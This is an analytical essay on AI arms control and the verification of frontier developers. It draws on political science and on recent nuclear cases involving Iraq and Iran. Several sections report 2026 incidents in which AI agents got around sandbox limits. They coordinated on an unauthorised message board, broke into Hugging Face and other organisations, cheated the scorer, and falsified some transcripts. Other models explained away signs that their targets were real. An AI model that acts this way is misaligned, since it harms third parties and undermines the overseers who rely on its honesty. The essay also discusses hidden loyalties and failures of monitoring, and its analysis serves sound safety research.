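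Another objection is that companies have no armies. Building a large military force today takes many people and a long time, so the state would notice. Forethought replies that a plotter might instead take over autonomous weapons that the state had already deployed, or build new ones quickly in automated factories. Davidson suggested in the AXRP interview that controlling 10 per cent of military systems could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. These replies are good for a heavily automated army, but weak while human soldiers operate most weapons.

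Staff are probably the best protection against misuse by insiders at present. Forethought judged in 2025 that nobody could easily give a leading model a hidden loyalty without colleagues noticing, because the work was difficult and the deception was easy to detect. Employees had also shown that they would resist their leaders, as when Google workers asked for limits on military use. But if AI systems did most of the research, an executive could have them build in the hidden loyalty, and few people would be in a position to object.

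The replies about rivals and staff both depend on AI taking over AI research. If several developers reached that point together and kept people involved in checking the work, both objections would remain strong. The case for preparing early is that companies could quickly lose the protection that rivals and staff provide, and someone who had already gained sole control would have little reason to restore it.

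### Keeping power divided

Most of Forethought's remedies are meant to prevent anyone from acting alone. Developers would train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone tamper with later models. They would divide the development of each model among separate teams and apply security rules even to their most senior executives. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought also recommends outside audits for hidden loyalties and protection for whistleblowers.

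A powerful leader might remove these measures. Forethought replies that removing some of them requires another party's consent, and that a government, for example, cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this less reassuring, because the department penalised the company after it refused to loosen its terms. But the dispute lasted months and became public, so the terms at least made the change harder to carry out quietly.

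Forethought also advises against putting all frontier development into one centralised project unless other risks make it necessary. This conflicts with the 1946 plan for atomic energy, which relied on a single international owner. A single owner could stop nations from racing each other, but its leaders would have no equally capable rival. Forethought accepts that centralisation might improve security and reduce competitive pressure, so the choice depends on whether a reader considers competition between nations or misuse by the project's leaders the greater danger.

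### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, was supposed to have no contact with the internet or the other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around both restrictions. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI described these as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

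The company then let in three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

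Judging by the reasoning they wrote down, the agents wanted to cheat in the test. An agent passed by retrieving a hidden piece of information called a flag. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they soon found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the flags were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

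As far as anyone has shown, nobody on OpenAI's staff intended the attack, but the agents acted deliberately in pursuit of a goal and were not simply confused about where they were. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in, and the investigators found that they realised it was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI also reported that some agents refused to take part and that a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

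OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. Models sometimes earn rewards in ways their designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, complex cheating became more common and the training process rewarded it. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. Agents adopted goals from one another, and at least one overcame its doubts after another told it to go ahead.

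OpenAI's own procedures failed too. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI discovered its agents' role only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion.

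The three outside researchers spent only six days in total at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning, so their findings are better evidence of what the agents were trying to do than of what OpenAI's managers knew. Hugging Face, the victim, reached a similar view of OpenAI's intent. TechCentral.ie quotes its chief executive, Clément Delangue, as strongly believing there was "no malicious intent on their part".

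### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

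| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation, and continued |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
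| Internal research model | Broke into a company unrelated to the exercise | Eventually realised that the target was real, and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic at first thought these cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers want). Its explanation was that the models attacked real companies because they believed the companies were simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It found that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. But it found no sign that they had pursued goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

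The evidence for this change came partly from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at points in the original run and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown individual results from the run, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

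Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30 per cent figure may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

In another experiment, Anthropic tested whether flawed training could cause such behaviour by deliberately training a model on 80 sets of practice tasks that allowed cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this model tried to break out of simulated test environments and attack other organisations' simulated systems. The same model before this training, and several publicly available models, misbehaved less. The result supports OpenAI's explanation of its own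 incident, although Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause of either company's problems.

### Harm without weaponisation

Nobody appears to have ordered these attacks, so they do not count as weaponisation and do not support the strong reading of the argument. Even if Premise 3 were false of every frontier developer, their models could still break into other people's computers.

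The cautious reading gains more from them. It originally compared the cost of control, *k*, with the risk of weaponisation that control would remove. Let *u* be the chance of serious unintended harm, *M* the loss it would cause and *v* the share of this risk that control would remove. Control is then worth its price when

*p* × *r* × *L* + *u* × *v* × *M* > *k*.

Evidence that a company is peaceful reduces *p*, the chance that it weaponises the capability, but not *u*, the chance of an accident. Suppose weaponisation has a 1 per cent chance and would cause a loss of 1,000 units, while an accident has a 20 per cent chance and would cause a loss of 50. Each contributes an expected loss of 10 units, so complete proof of good intent would remove only half the total. The damage in 2026 was much smaller than what a deliberate attack on a power grid might cause, which is a reason to set *M*, the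 loss from an accident, well below *L*, the loss from weaponisation. But *M* could grow as models become more capable, even if companies' motives stay the same.

The incidents also make the absence of known deliberate attacks weaker evidence that none have happened. Anthropic reached two of the first three organisations affected, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic itself missed the January case for more than six months. In a letter about the first three incidents, Rep. Casar's office doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic found that its models had not tried to conceal what they did. Since the break-ins went unnoticed for so long anyway, outsiders would probably miss many that a company wanted to hide.

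A developer that ordered an attack might also blame its agents. A nuclear power programme can provide similar political cover, because the innocent explanation is sometimes true. Investigators would need to see what instructions people had given, and the agents' records may not be fully reliable. In small tests, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. They saw no sign that the agents were trying to fool people rather than the scorer.

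### Whether these were failures of containment

One reply is that the companies failed to contain models during dangerous tests, so the incidents have little to do with arms control. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. On this view, the incidents are more like laboratory accidents than steps towards a weapon, and the remedy is better containment.

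Checks on the test itself would have helped at OpenAI in June 2026. Before a test, a developer can verify that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution and tell the model which systems are off limits. During the test, it can watch the model's actions and stop it if it strays. Someone looking for weaponisation would instead ask who instructs the model and whether they have prepared targets. Asking this at OpenAI would probably have uncovered nothing. But a company planning an attack could pass every containment test, since it would also want firm control over its models.

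But containment is only part of the explanation. In a separate test that Anthropic describes, the UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Anthropic acknowledges that containment and monitoring do not address why a model acts dangerously. OpenAI likewise concluded that its incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. METR has called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause, The Decoder reports.

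Ordinary customers face less risk than these tests might suggest. OpenAI found that, in the same kind of test, its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

A military customer might tell it to do that, as Anthropic's national security terms allowed, perhaps with fewer protections. An agent with a lawful target could then treat an unrelated company as part of its task, as Opus 4.7 did. Weaponisation and unintended harm need different checks, but weaponising a model could also make unintended harm more likely.

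## Whether intent can be known or bound

According to Premise 4, outsiders cannot see an actor's intent, and could not rely on it even if they could, because the actor may change its mind. If both claims are true, a rival government has no use for information about OpenAI's motives, and no promise by OpenAI or the US government can reassure it. Political scientists have argued over both claims for decades, mostly about armies and nuclear weapons.

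### Threat as capability times intent

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer proposed a formula for how threatening one government looks to another:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent.

Suppose an official scores a threat by multiplying the damage an actor could do by the chance that it will try. The threat disappears if either estimate is zero. A developer that could do 100 units of damage and has a 4 per cent chance of trying scores 4, as does a criminal gang that could do 10 units and has a 40 per cent chance of trying. The official might still treat them differently, because evidence that halved the estimate of the developer's intent would halve its score, whereas the official could do little about the gang except keep better tools away from it.

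Someone who fully accepts premise 4 assumes equally bad intent in every actor and so ranks them by capability alone. Governments rarely go that far. The political scientist Alexander Wendt pointed out in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons worried the US less than five North Korean ones would.

Intent is usually harder to estimate than capability. Robert Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* distinguishes the harm an actor can inflict from the perceived probability that it will do so. Jervis thought people could generally judge the harm more easily, though they may disagree even about that.

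Singer also worried that rival governments treat each other's weapons as evidence of hostile plans, which counts capability twice in the formula. If a rival doubles its arsenal and the official responds by doubling the estimate of its intent, the perceived threat quadruples, although the rival's plans may not have changed.

### Planning for a change of mind

John Mearsheimer makes the best-known argument for planning around rivals' capabilities in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). As a realist, he explains world politics mainly by states' competition for security when no higher authority can protect them. He argues that a prudent government prepares for what its rivals could do, because it can count their tanks but can never be certain what their leaders want. Even if it judges their aims correctly, those aims may change with new leaders or circumstances.

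Small annual risks add up. If a friendly government has a 2 per cent chance of turning hostile each year, the chance that it does so within 20 years is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent.

Its neighbour might need most of those 20 years to build a navy, so it cannot safely wait for the change.

The realist argument is strongest when intentions change faster than capabilities. In AI, an official's estimate of what a developer's models can do may be out of date within months, perhaps sooner than an estimate of what its leaders want. But turning a cyber-capable model into a weapon might take only days, so officials would have very little warning if those leaders changed their minds. Officials therefore have more reason to follow realist advice about AI, even though it is harder to follow.

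Ignoring intent can also be dangerous. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo writes that the twentieth century might have looked very different if British decision-makers had understood the scope of Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s. At the start of that decade France had a much stronger army than Germany, so a British official who looked only at capability would have worried more about France.

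### What a capability reveals about its owner

Outsiders can sometimes infer intent from a capability, depending on how many harmless actors would also have it. Let *h* be the chance of hostile intent before anyone learns about the capability, *a* the share of hostile actors that would hold it and *b* the share of harmless actors that would. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a holder is hostile is

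*h* × *a* / (*h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 5 per cent, and that all hostile actors and 90 per cent of harmless ones would hold the capability. Learning that an actor holds it then raises the chance of hostile intent only to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.855), or about 5.5 per cent. If only 2 per cent of harmless actors would hold it, the chance rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.019), or about 72 per cent.

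A capability that companies acquire in the ordinary course of business is very weak evidence of intent. A developer would want a strong coding model to sell, whatever else it planned, and it needs a version without misuse protections for safety tests. Even a defence contract is little evidence of how one American developer differs from another, because most of the leading ones now have such contracts.

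Other activities are closer to the 2 per cent case. A developer might keep serious software flaws secret, or rehearse attacks on a copy of a foreign power grid's control system without the operator's knowledge. It might rent servers under false names to disguise the source of an attack, or hide a large computing cluster from its own regulators. Each can have an innocent explanation. Security firms, for example, use disguised servers in tests their clients have authorised. Nobody has measured how many harmless companies do such things, so placing these activities near the 2 per cent case is a judgement.

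A hostile developer would also try to hide its intent. Suppose only a fifth of hostile developers would do something so revealing where outsiders could notice.

| Share of harmless actors showing the sign | Share of hostile actors showing it | Chance of hostile intent if outsiders see the sign | Chance if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 2% | 100% | 72% | 0% |
| 2% | 20% | 34% | 4.1% |

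In the last row, seeing the sign is still a good reason to investigate, but not seeing it lowers the suspicion only from 5 to 4.1 per cent. Concealment is a real possibility in international politics. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* describes situations in which states resolved to fight imitate states that are not, to catch the other side unprepared.

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. A government that already puts the chance of hostile intent at 40 per cent would raise it to about 43 per cent on learning of an ordinary commercial capability. A friendlier government that starts at 5 per cent would raise its estimate to 5.5 per cent. Both would have reasoned correctly, and they would disagree about as much as before.

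### Iraq and an intent that analysts assumed

Premise 4 holds only if capability is easier to judge than intent. American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's capability in October 2002, when they concluded that it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, although the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned to Iraq the following month after four years away. By early March 2003 the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the US and its allies invaded that month.

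The Iraq Survey Group, which the US set up to look for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended, and had been deliberately ambiguous about his weapons to deter Iran.

A presidential commission found in 2005 that analysts had assumed Iraq had such weapons and had in effect demanded proof that it did not. Saddam's past behaviour made that assumption seem natural. Analysts had used a belief about his aims to fill gaps in the evidence about what he possessed, the reverse of the inference that premise 4 recommends.

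The case is a warning against worst-case estimates of capability, but it does not show that outsiders cannot measure capability. The agencies did badly partly because they had gone without inspectors since 1998, and the inspectors who returned were getting the nuclear question right.

### Iran before and after the strikes

US intelligence agencies judged Iran's nuclear capability and intent separately. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. But she added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. By June the stock included roughly 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further.

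Few governments with only peaceful aims would make uranium like this, so it was evidence of more than an interest in electricity. But a government might make it either because it was hedging or because it had decided to build a bomb. Suppose, again for illustration, that 70 per cent of governments are harmless, and 1 per cent of those would enrich to this level; 25 per cent are hedging, and half of those would; and 5 per cent are building a bomb, and all of those would. A government that enriched to this level would then have a 4 per cent chance of being harmless, 69 per cent of hedging and 27 per cent of building a bomb. The stockpile could therefore justify alarm without contradicting Gabbard.

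Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the US bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. President Trump said Gabbard's agencies were wrong. Someone who accepted the agencies' view of Iran's intent could still have supported the strikes, reasoning that Khamenei might change his mind and leave others too little time to respond. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) cites a Reuters report that, before the strikes, US intelligence estimated Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb, and afterwards raised the estimate to nine to twelve months. The later estimate had not changed by May 2026.

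The strikes therefore added about six months, but Iran also stopped inspectors from visiting the bombed sites, so outsiders lost much of their ability to measure its reduced capability. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that the IAEA had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment facility at Isfahan on the day Israel attacked. A year later the agency had no information on the enriched uranium and was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

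By January 2026, intelligence agencies had found little evidence that Iran had resumed high-level enrichment or begun work on a warhead, according to TRT World's *Trump weighs Iran strike despite intel saying no imminent nuclear threat*. The US and Israel attacked again on 28 February and killed Khamenei on the first day. His son Mojtaba succeeded him.

American agencies now think that Iran's new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more willing to build nuclear weapons than his father was, according to Gulf News' *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms* (2026). News outlets described this assessment differently. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reports that he is seeking a warhead for a long-range missile, whereas Israel National News' *US intelligence* (2026) reports only that he is more open to building a bomb.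 Gabbard's testimony had distinguished between being open to building a bomb and having ordered one.

A former CIA analyst argues in War on the Rocks' *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* that the attacks on Iran shifted power towards military hardliners and removed the elder Khamenei's caution. If so, Mearsheimer was right that intentions can change quickly, but the governments that attacked Iran because of its capability helped cause the change. Barnard and colleagues had a similar fear in 1946, that suspicion would create secret programmes. Nobody can know whether Iran would have built a bomb without the attacks.

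The conflict remained unsettled in late November 2026. A memorandum in June had ended the main fighting, but Newsroom America's *FDD Brief* (2026) reported on 20 November that skirmishes were escalating. Yeni Safak's *Iran retains an estimated 1,500-2,500 missiles, WSJ reports* said that the US was relying on sanctions and a blockade, and that officials had low confidence in the missile estimate. CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* (2026) reported that Israel wanted another joint operation but that it was unclear whether Trump was willing.

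Both sides could find support for their suspicions. On 13 November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran is thought to keep its enriched uranium, and asked for access. Iran's nuclear chief replied that the agency must first condemn the attacks, and that Iran built underground for protection rather than secrecy, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). A buried plant is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it was before the strikes, because even a peaceful operator would have a reason to build underground now that two countries have bombed Iran's plants. After Trump said there were signs that Iran was exploring chemical and biological weapons, Iran accused the US of reusing "the same fraudulent script" as in Iraq.

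### Promises that cost something

If rivals cannot easily learn a government's intent, the government might still bind itself. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the US could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained an overwhelming advantage. Adversaries who expected such a threat might otherwise attack before the US gained that advantage. Patell and Guest are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, but think fear of one could be enough to start a war.

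They first consider costly signals, which are actions whose cost reveals something about an actor to its rivals or changes what the actor will later want to do. In their model, a state is either restrained or aggressive, and only the state knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival waits, the state gains its advantage and can exploit it or leave it unused.

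Suppose a preventive war would leave the state 10 units worse off, and exploiting the advantage would be worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. The state could publicly promise restraint and accept a penalty of 20 for breaking its word, perhaps in lost reputation. An aggressive state would make the promise, wait, break it and still gain 80. In this model, an aggressive state keeps the promise only if the penalty is at least 100. Both kinds of state make the same promise, so the rival never learns which kind it faces, but with a large enough penalty it doesn't need to know, because neither kind would gain by breaking the promise.

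Money spent in advance does not show that a state is restrained either. A restrained state would pay up to 10 units to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 110, because it would avoid the war and keep the prize. An aggressive state would therefore match any payment a restrained one would make. Spending that continues regardless of what the state does has the same weakness.

A more promising option is for the state to put down a deposit that it loses if it misbehaves. For example, the US could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the US attacked. But the deposit might have to be enormous, and a state with overwhelming power might take its chips back by force.

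Patell and Guest call the underlying difficulty the power shift problem. A future advantage may be worth more than any penalty that seems large today. If AI makes a country vastly richer, the threat of losing a trillion-dollar deposit might not deter it from breaking a promise. Other countries might also be too weak by then to penalise it, and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary.

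The type shift problem is that intentions may change, especially as domination becomes possible. A sincere president cannot guarantee a successor's aims, or even be sure of his or her own behaviour with far more power. If each of the next four administrations had a 15 per cent chance of abandoning restraint, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 48 per cent (1 − 0.85⁴). Appointing officials with a record of restraint might help a little, but none of them has held that kind of power.

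### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee is a step that makes a feared action very hard or impossible for an actor, whatever the actor later wants. If it worked and rivals could confirm this, they would no longer have to guess at the actor's intent, so the guarantee would answer both halves of premise 4.

Patell and Guest suggest that the US could guarantee that its AI systems lack certain abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons, or would refuse to use them even if an operator asked. They also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. A missile that is disabled when it enters a particular country's airspace might be simpler, because it would only have to determine its location, not who started the war.

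None of these measures is close to ready. Developers cannot make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training behind the refusals. Rivals would have to check every known system and satisfy themselves that no secret one existed. A model that refused to attack anyone might still help scientists invent something with military uses, or help engineers build a successor without the restriction. Hardware that could enforce some of these limits might take several years to develop.

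A successful guarantee could also be dangerous. If each model preserved the restriction in the next one, people might lose the ability to correct a model whose goals had gone wrong. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in loyalty to a small group, the danger Forethought sees in hidden loyalties.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about weaker measures because real adversaries are uncertain. Let *q* be the chance, in a rival's view, that the US will threaten its survival, *W* the loss if that happens and *c* the cost to the rival of a preventive war. In a simple version of their argument, the rival attacks when

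*q* × *W* > *c*.

If *W* is ten times *c*, the rival attacks once *q* exceeds 10 per cent. Suppose the rival sees a 40 per cent chance that AI could give anyone such an advantage, a 60 per cent chance that the US would be the one to get it and a 50 per cent chance that the US would use it against the rival. Then *q* is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12 per cent, and the rival attacks. If diplomacy and new legal limits lowered the chance of US use from 50 to 40 per cent, *q* would fall to 9.6 per cent and the rival would wait. But if the rival were certain that the US would gain the advantage, the chance of US use would have to fall from 50 per cent to 10 per cent or less for the rival to wait.

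### Whether anyone would believe the US

Some Americans may object to making concessions to their country's adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that the US would be acting in its own interest, because even a war it would probably win could be ruinous. They point out that the US sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory during the Cold War. This is a good answer if preventive war is a serious risk, but researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is. If the risk is tiny, the US might give up useful options for very little benefit.

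A more practical objection is that some signals could alarm the rivals they are meant to reassure. For example, rivals might take new oversight rules for secret AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are on the way. Patell and Guest acknowledge this risk but expect the benefits to outweigh it.

Reputation is a bigger problem. The paper notes that a record of restraint makes promises more believable, and proposes giving Congress more say over first strikes. It is dated 23 February 2026, five days before the US and Israel attacked Iran for the second time in nine months. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt a voluntary American promise after that. China has nuclear weapons and Iran does not, so the official need not expect the same treatment, but a promise alone would now reassure fewer people.

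The measures are also mostly for governments, although companies build the models. Patell and Guest give several reasons, including that rivals may regard a company's capability as the state's. They quote a study by Xiao, which reports that Chinese military researchers consistently connected Google DeepMind's abilities with American state power after the company's AlphaGo reached superhuman skill at the board game Go.

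A developer's own assurances are less convincing if rival governments believe its government could use its technology whatever the developer intends. The Pentagon's contracts and Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic give them some reason to believe this. A company's voluntary rules can also change, as several did between 2024 and 2026. To reassure a foreign government, a developer would probably need its own government to accept limits too.

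### Restraining states and terrorists differently

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that powerful states will trust one another. They propose restraining rival states by influencing their intent, and "rogue actors" (terrorists and small pariah states) by limiting their capability.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff between states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert damage to the training process, then move to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to start. The threat affects intent only in the sense of what a government decides to attempt, since its leaders might still want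 to dominate the world.

Hendrycks and colleagues think rogue actors are too unpredictable to deter with threats of punishment, so they rely on controls over chips, weights and models, which Toner expected to fail as costs fell. This division fits Singer's formula, since governments can tolerate more capability in actors whose intent they can lower by threatening punishment. With other actors, they can only reduce capability.

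The sabotage half depends on premise 4 more than it first seems to. A rival must decide whether a data centre is training a model meant for domination or an ordinary commercial one, and the two may look alike from outside. Suppose 5 per cent of large training projects were bids for domination, and all of these and 30 per cent of the others would set off an alarm. Only about 15 per cent of alarms would be correct, so a state that sabotaged every suspicious project would mostly hit commercial ones. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

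Patell and Guest question whether AI could give one country a decisive advantage, since that country would also have to protect itself from nuclear retaliation. They also criticise a later paper by Hendrycks and Khoja for asserting that states cannot trust their rivals with superintelligence without considering whether a state could earn that trust. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that restraint is hardest to prove in the case they fear most, where one side is clearly about to win, and Patell and Guest largely concede this.

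Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks on AI projects to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant. Stuxnet did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment, and the bombing in 2025 delayed the programme by about six months but led to the loss of the inspectors. The comparison is imperfect because each side in the AI standoff is supposed to be able to sabotage the other, whereas Iran could not threaten American nuclear plants. A deterrent can also work without being used. Still, Iran's case suggests that an attack that fails to destroy a capability may leave its owner more hostile and harder to monitor.

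Neither half of the strategy would do much to restrain a frontier developer that itself wanted to misuse a model. In one half, rival states would spy on the developer and perhaps sabotage it, as though it were part of its government. In the other, its own government would rely on it to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Restraining the developer would fall mainly to its home government, which might be one of its largest customers.

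## How verification of AI developers depends on the premises

A government that wants to check a frontier developer must choose what to inspect. Researchers have proposed limiting the models a company can train, allowing the models but checking what its chips compute, building rules into the chips, and sending auditors into the company. A government that accepts all four premises will choose differently from one that doubts that intent is always hidden or that the step to a weapon is always short.

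An imaginary company, Calder, can illustrate all four designs. It owns 10,000 advanced chips in a single data centre and has a model about as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra. If Calder is honest, it only sells the model to companies that want to find flaws in their own software. If it is deceptive, it runs the same business, but its leaders also plan to break into a rival's network and keep 64 unreported chips in a rented warehouse.

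### Limiting what developers can train

The strictest design stops developers from making more capable models, much as the 1946 plan would have stopped nations from mining uranium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how inspectors could check a ban on training runs above an agreed amount of computation.

Inspectors would begin by finding the chips. Governments would report how many they held, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody could remove one unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and developers may learn to spread one training run across many sites. Future chips might report their location by timing signals to servers in known places, but anyone who extracted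 a chip's secret key could fake its location.

The next step is compute accounting. Calder keeps a register of every job its chips have run, and inspectors re-run a sample to check that the register is accurate. Calder could have secretly used at most the chip-hours that inspectors cannot account for. In 30 days, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 97 per cent, 216,000 chip-hours remain. That is too few for a forbidden training run that needs 2 million, but Calder could complete one in a little over nine months if the same amount went unaccounted for every month. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unaccounted chip-hours over time, as they would with missing plutonium at a reprocessing plant.

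They could also limit how fast chips exchange data. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to anything outside. The group could still answer customers' questions in text, which takes little data, but could not efficiently join a large training run, where chips constantly exchange large updates. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to a developer's code.

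Scher would limit research as well as chips, and the research limits need their own checks. An AI system could read a developer's code and report only suspected violations, so that inspectors would not see the rest. Inspectors could also review large training runs for methods unknown when the ban began. A company might develop such a method on a small hidden cluster, but it would probably want to use it on its large, monitored one. Outside tests might then reveal a model that had improved more than the permitted computation and research could explain, though Scher would treat this only as a reason to investigate.

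This design depends on premise 4, that outsiders can neither see intent nor rely on it. Much of its appeal comes from premise 2, because if a finished model can be turned into a weapon within hours, governments may have to act before anyone trains it. But the design works only if premise 1 is false for training, since limiting chips achieves little if know-how is enough to build the model.

If turning a model into a weapon is slow and easy to see, the cap is a serious mistake, because the world gives up better medicine and software for protection it could have had by giving up less. Scher also warns that officials could misuse some of these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. The cap also does nothing about models that already exist. Governments could order Calder to delete its weights, but they would struggle to confirm that it had kept no copy.

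### Permitting the model and checking its use

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how developers could keep working while another government checks that they follow agreed rules. But inspectors who could read everything would also learn Calder's trade secrets and see its customers' data.

Calder would declare its data centre, and inspectors would examine the hardware and keep monitoring it. Each time the chips ran a job, the system would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes the data and code without revealing them. If Calder later altered its record of the data and code, the record would no longer match the commitment. Calder would then send the full record, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and inspected. Computers there would confirm the match and run the other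 government's tests on the record. That government would learn only whether Calder had complied, and Calder would not learn what the tests looked for.

The commitments could come from security features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices in the network equipment around the chips. Harack and colleagues see serious problems with adding new mechanisms to the chips, because nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and a new design would take years to become common. Simpler devices outside the chip might take only months to build and install. Even so, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, and that developing the ability to do so would take up to five years of serious effort. They expected compliance with detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain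 hard to verify even then.

The design can work even if premise 4 is true, because inspectors don't have to find out what Calder's leaders want. It can work only if premise 2 is at least partly false, because a violation must leave a trace that inspectors see in time. The declared chips must also include nearly all the chips that matter, which is much harder to ensure for running a model than for training one.

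Suppose an attack takes 100 copies of the model, each running on eight chips for 16 hours. That is 12,800 chip-hours, so the 216,000 that inspectors could not account for at Calder would be enough for 16 such attacks a month. To rule out even one, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.8 per cent of the chip-hours. The warehouse is a further problem, because its 64 chips could run eight copies at once and would produce no commitments.

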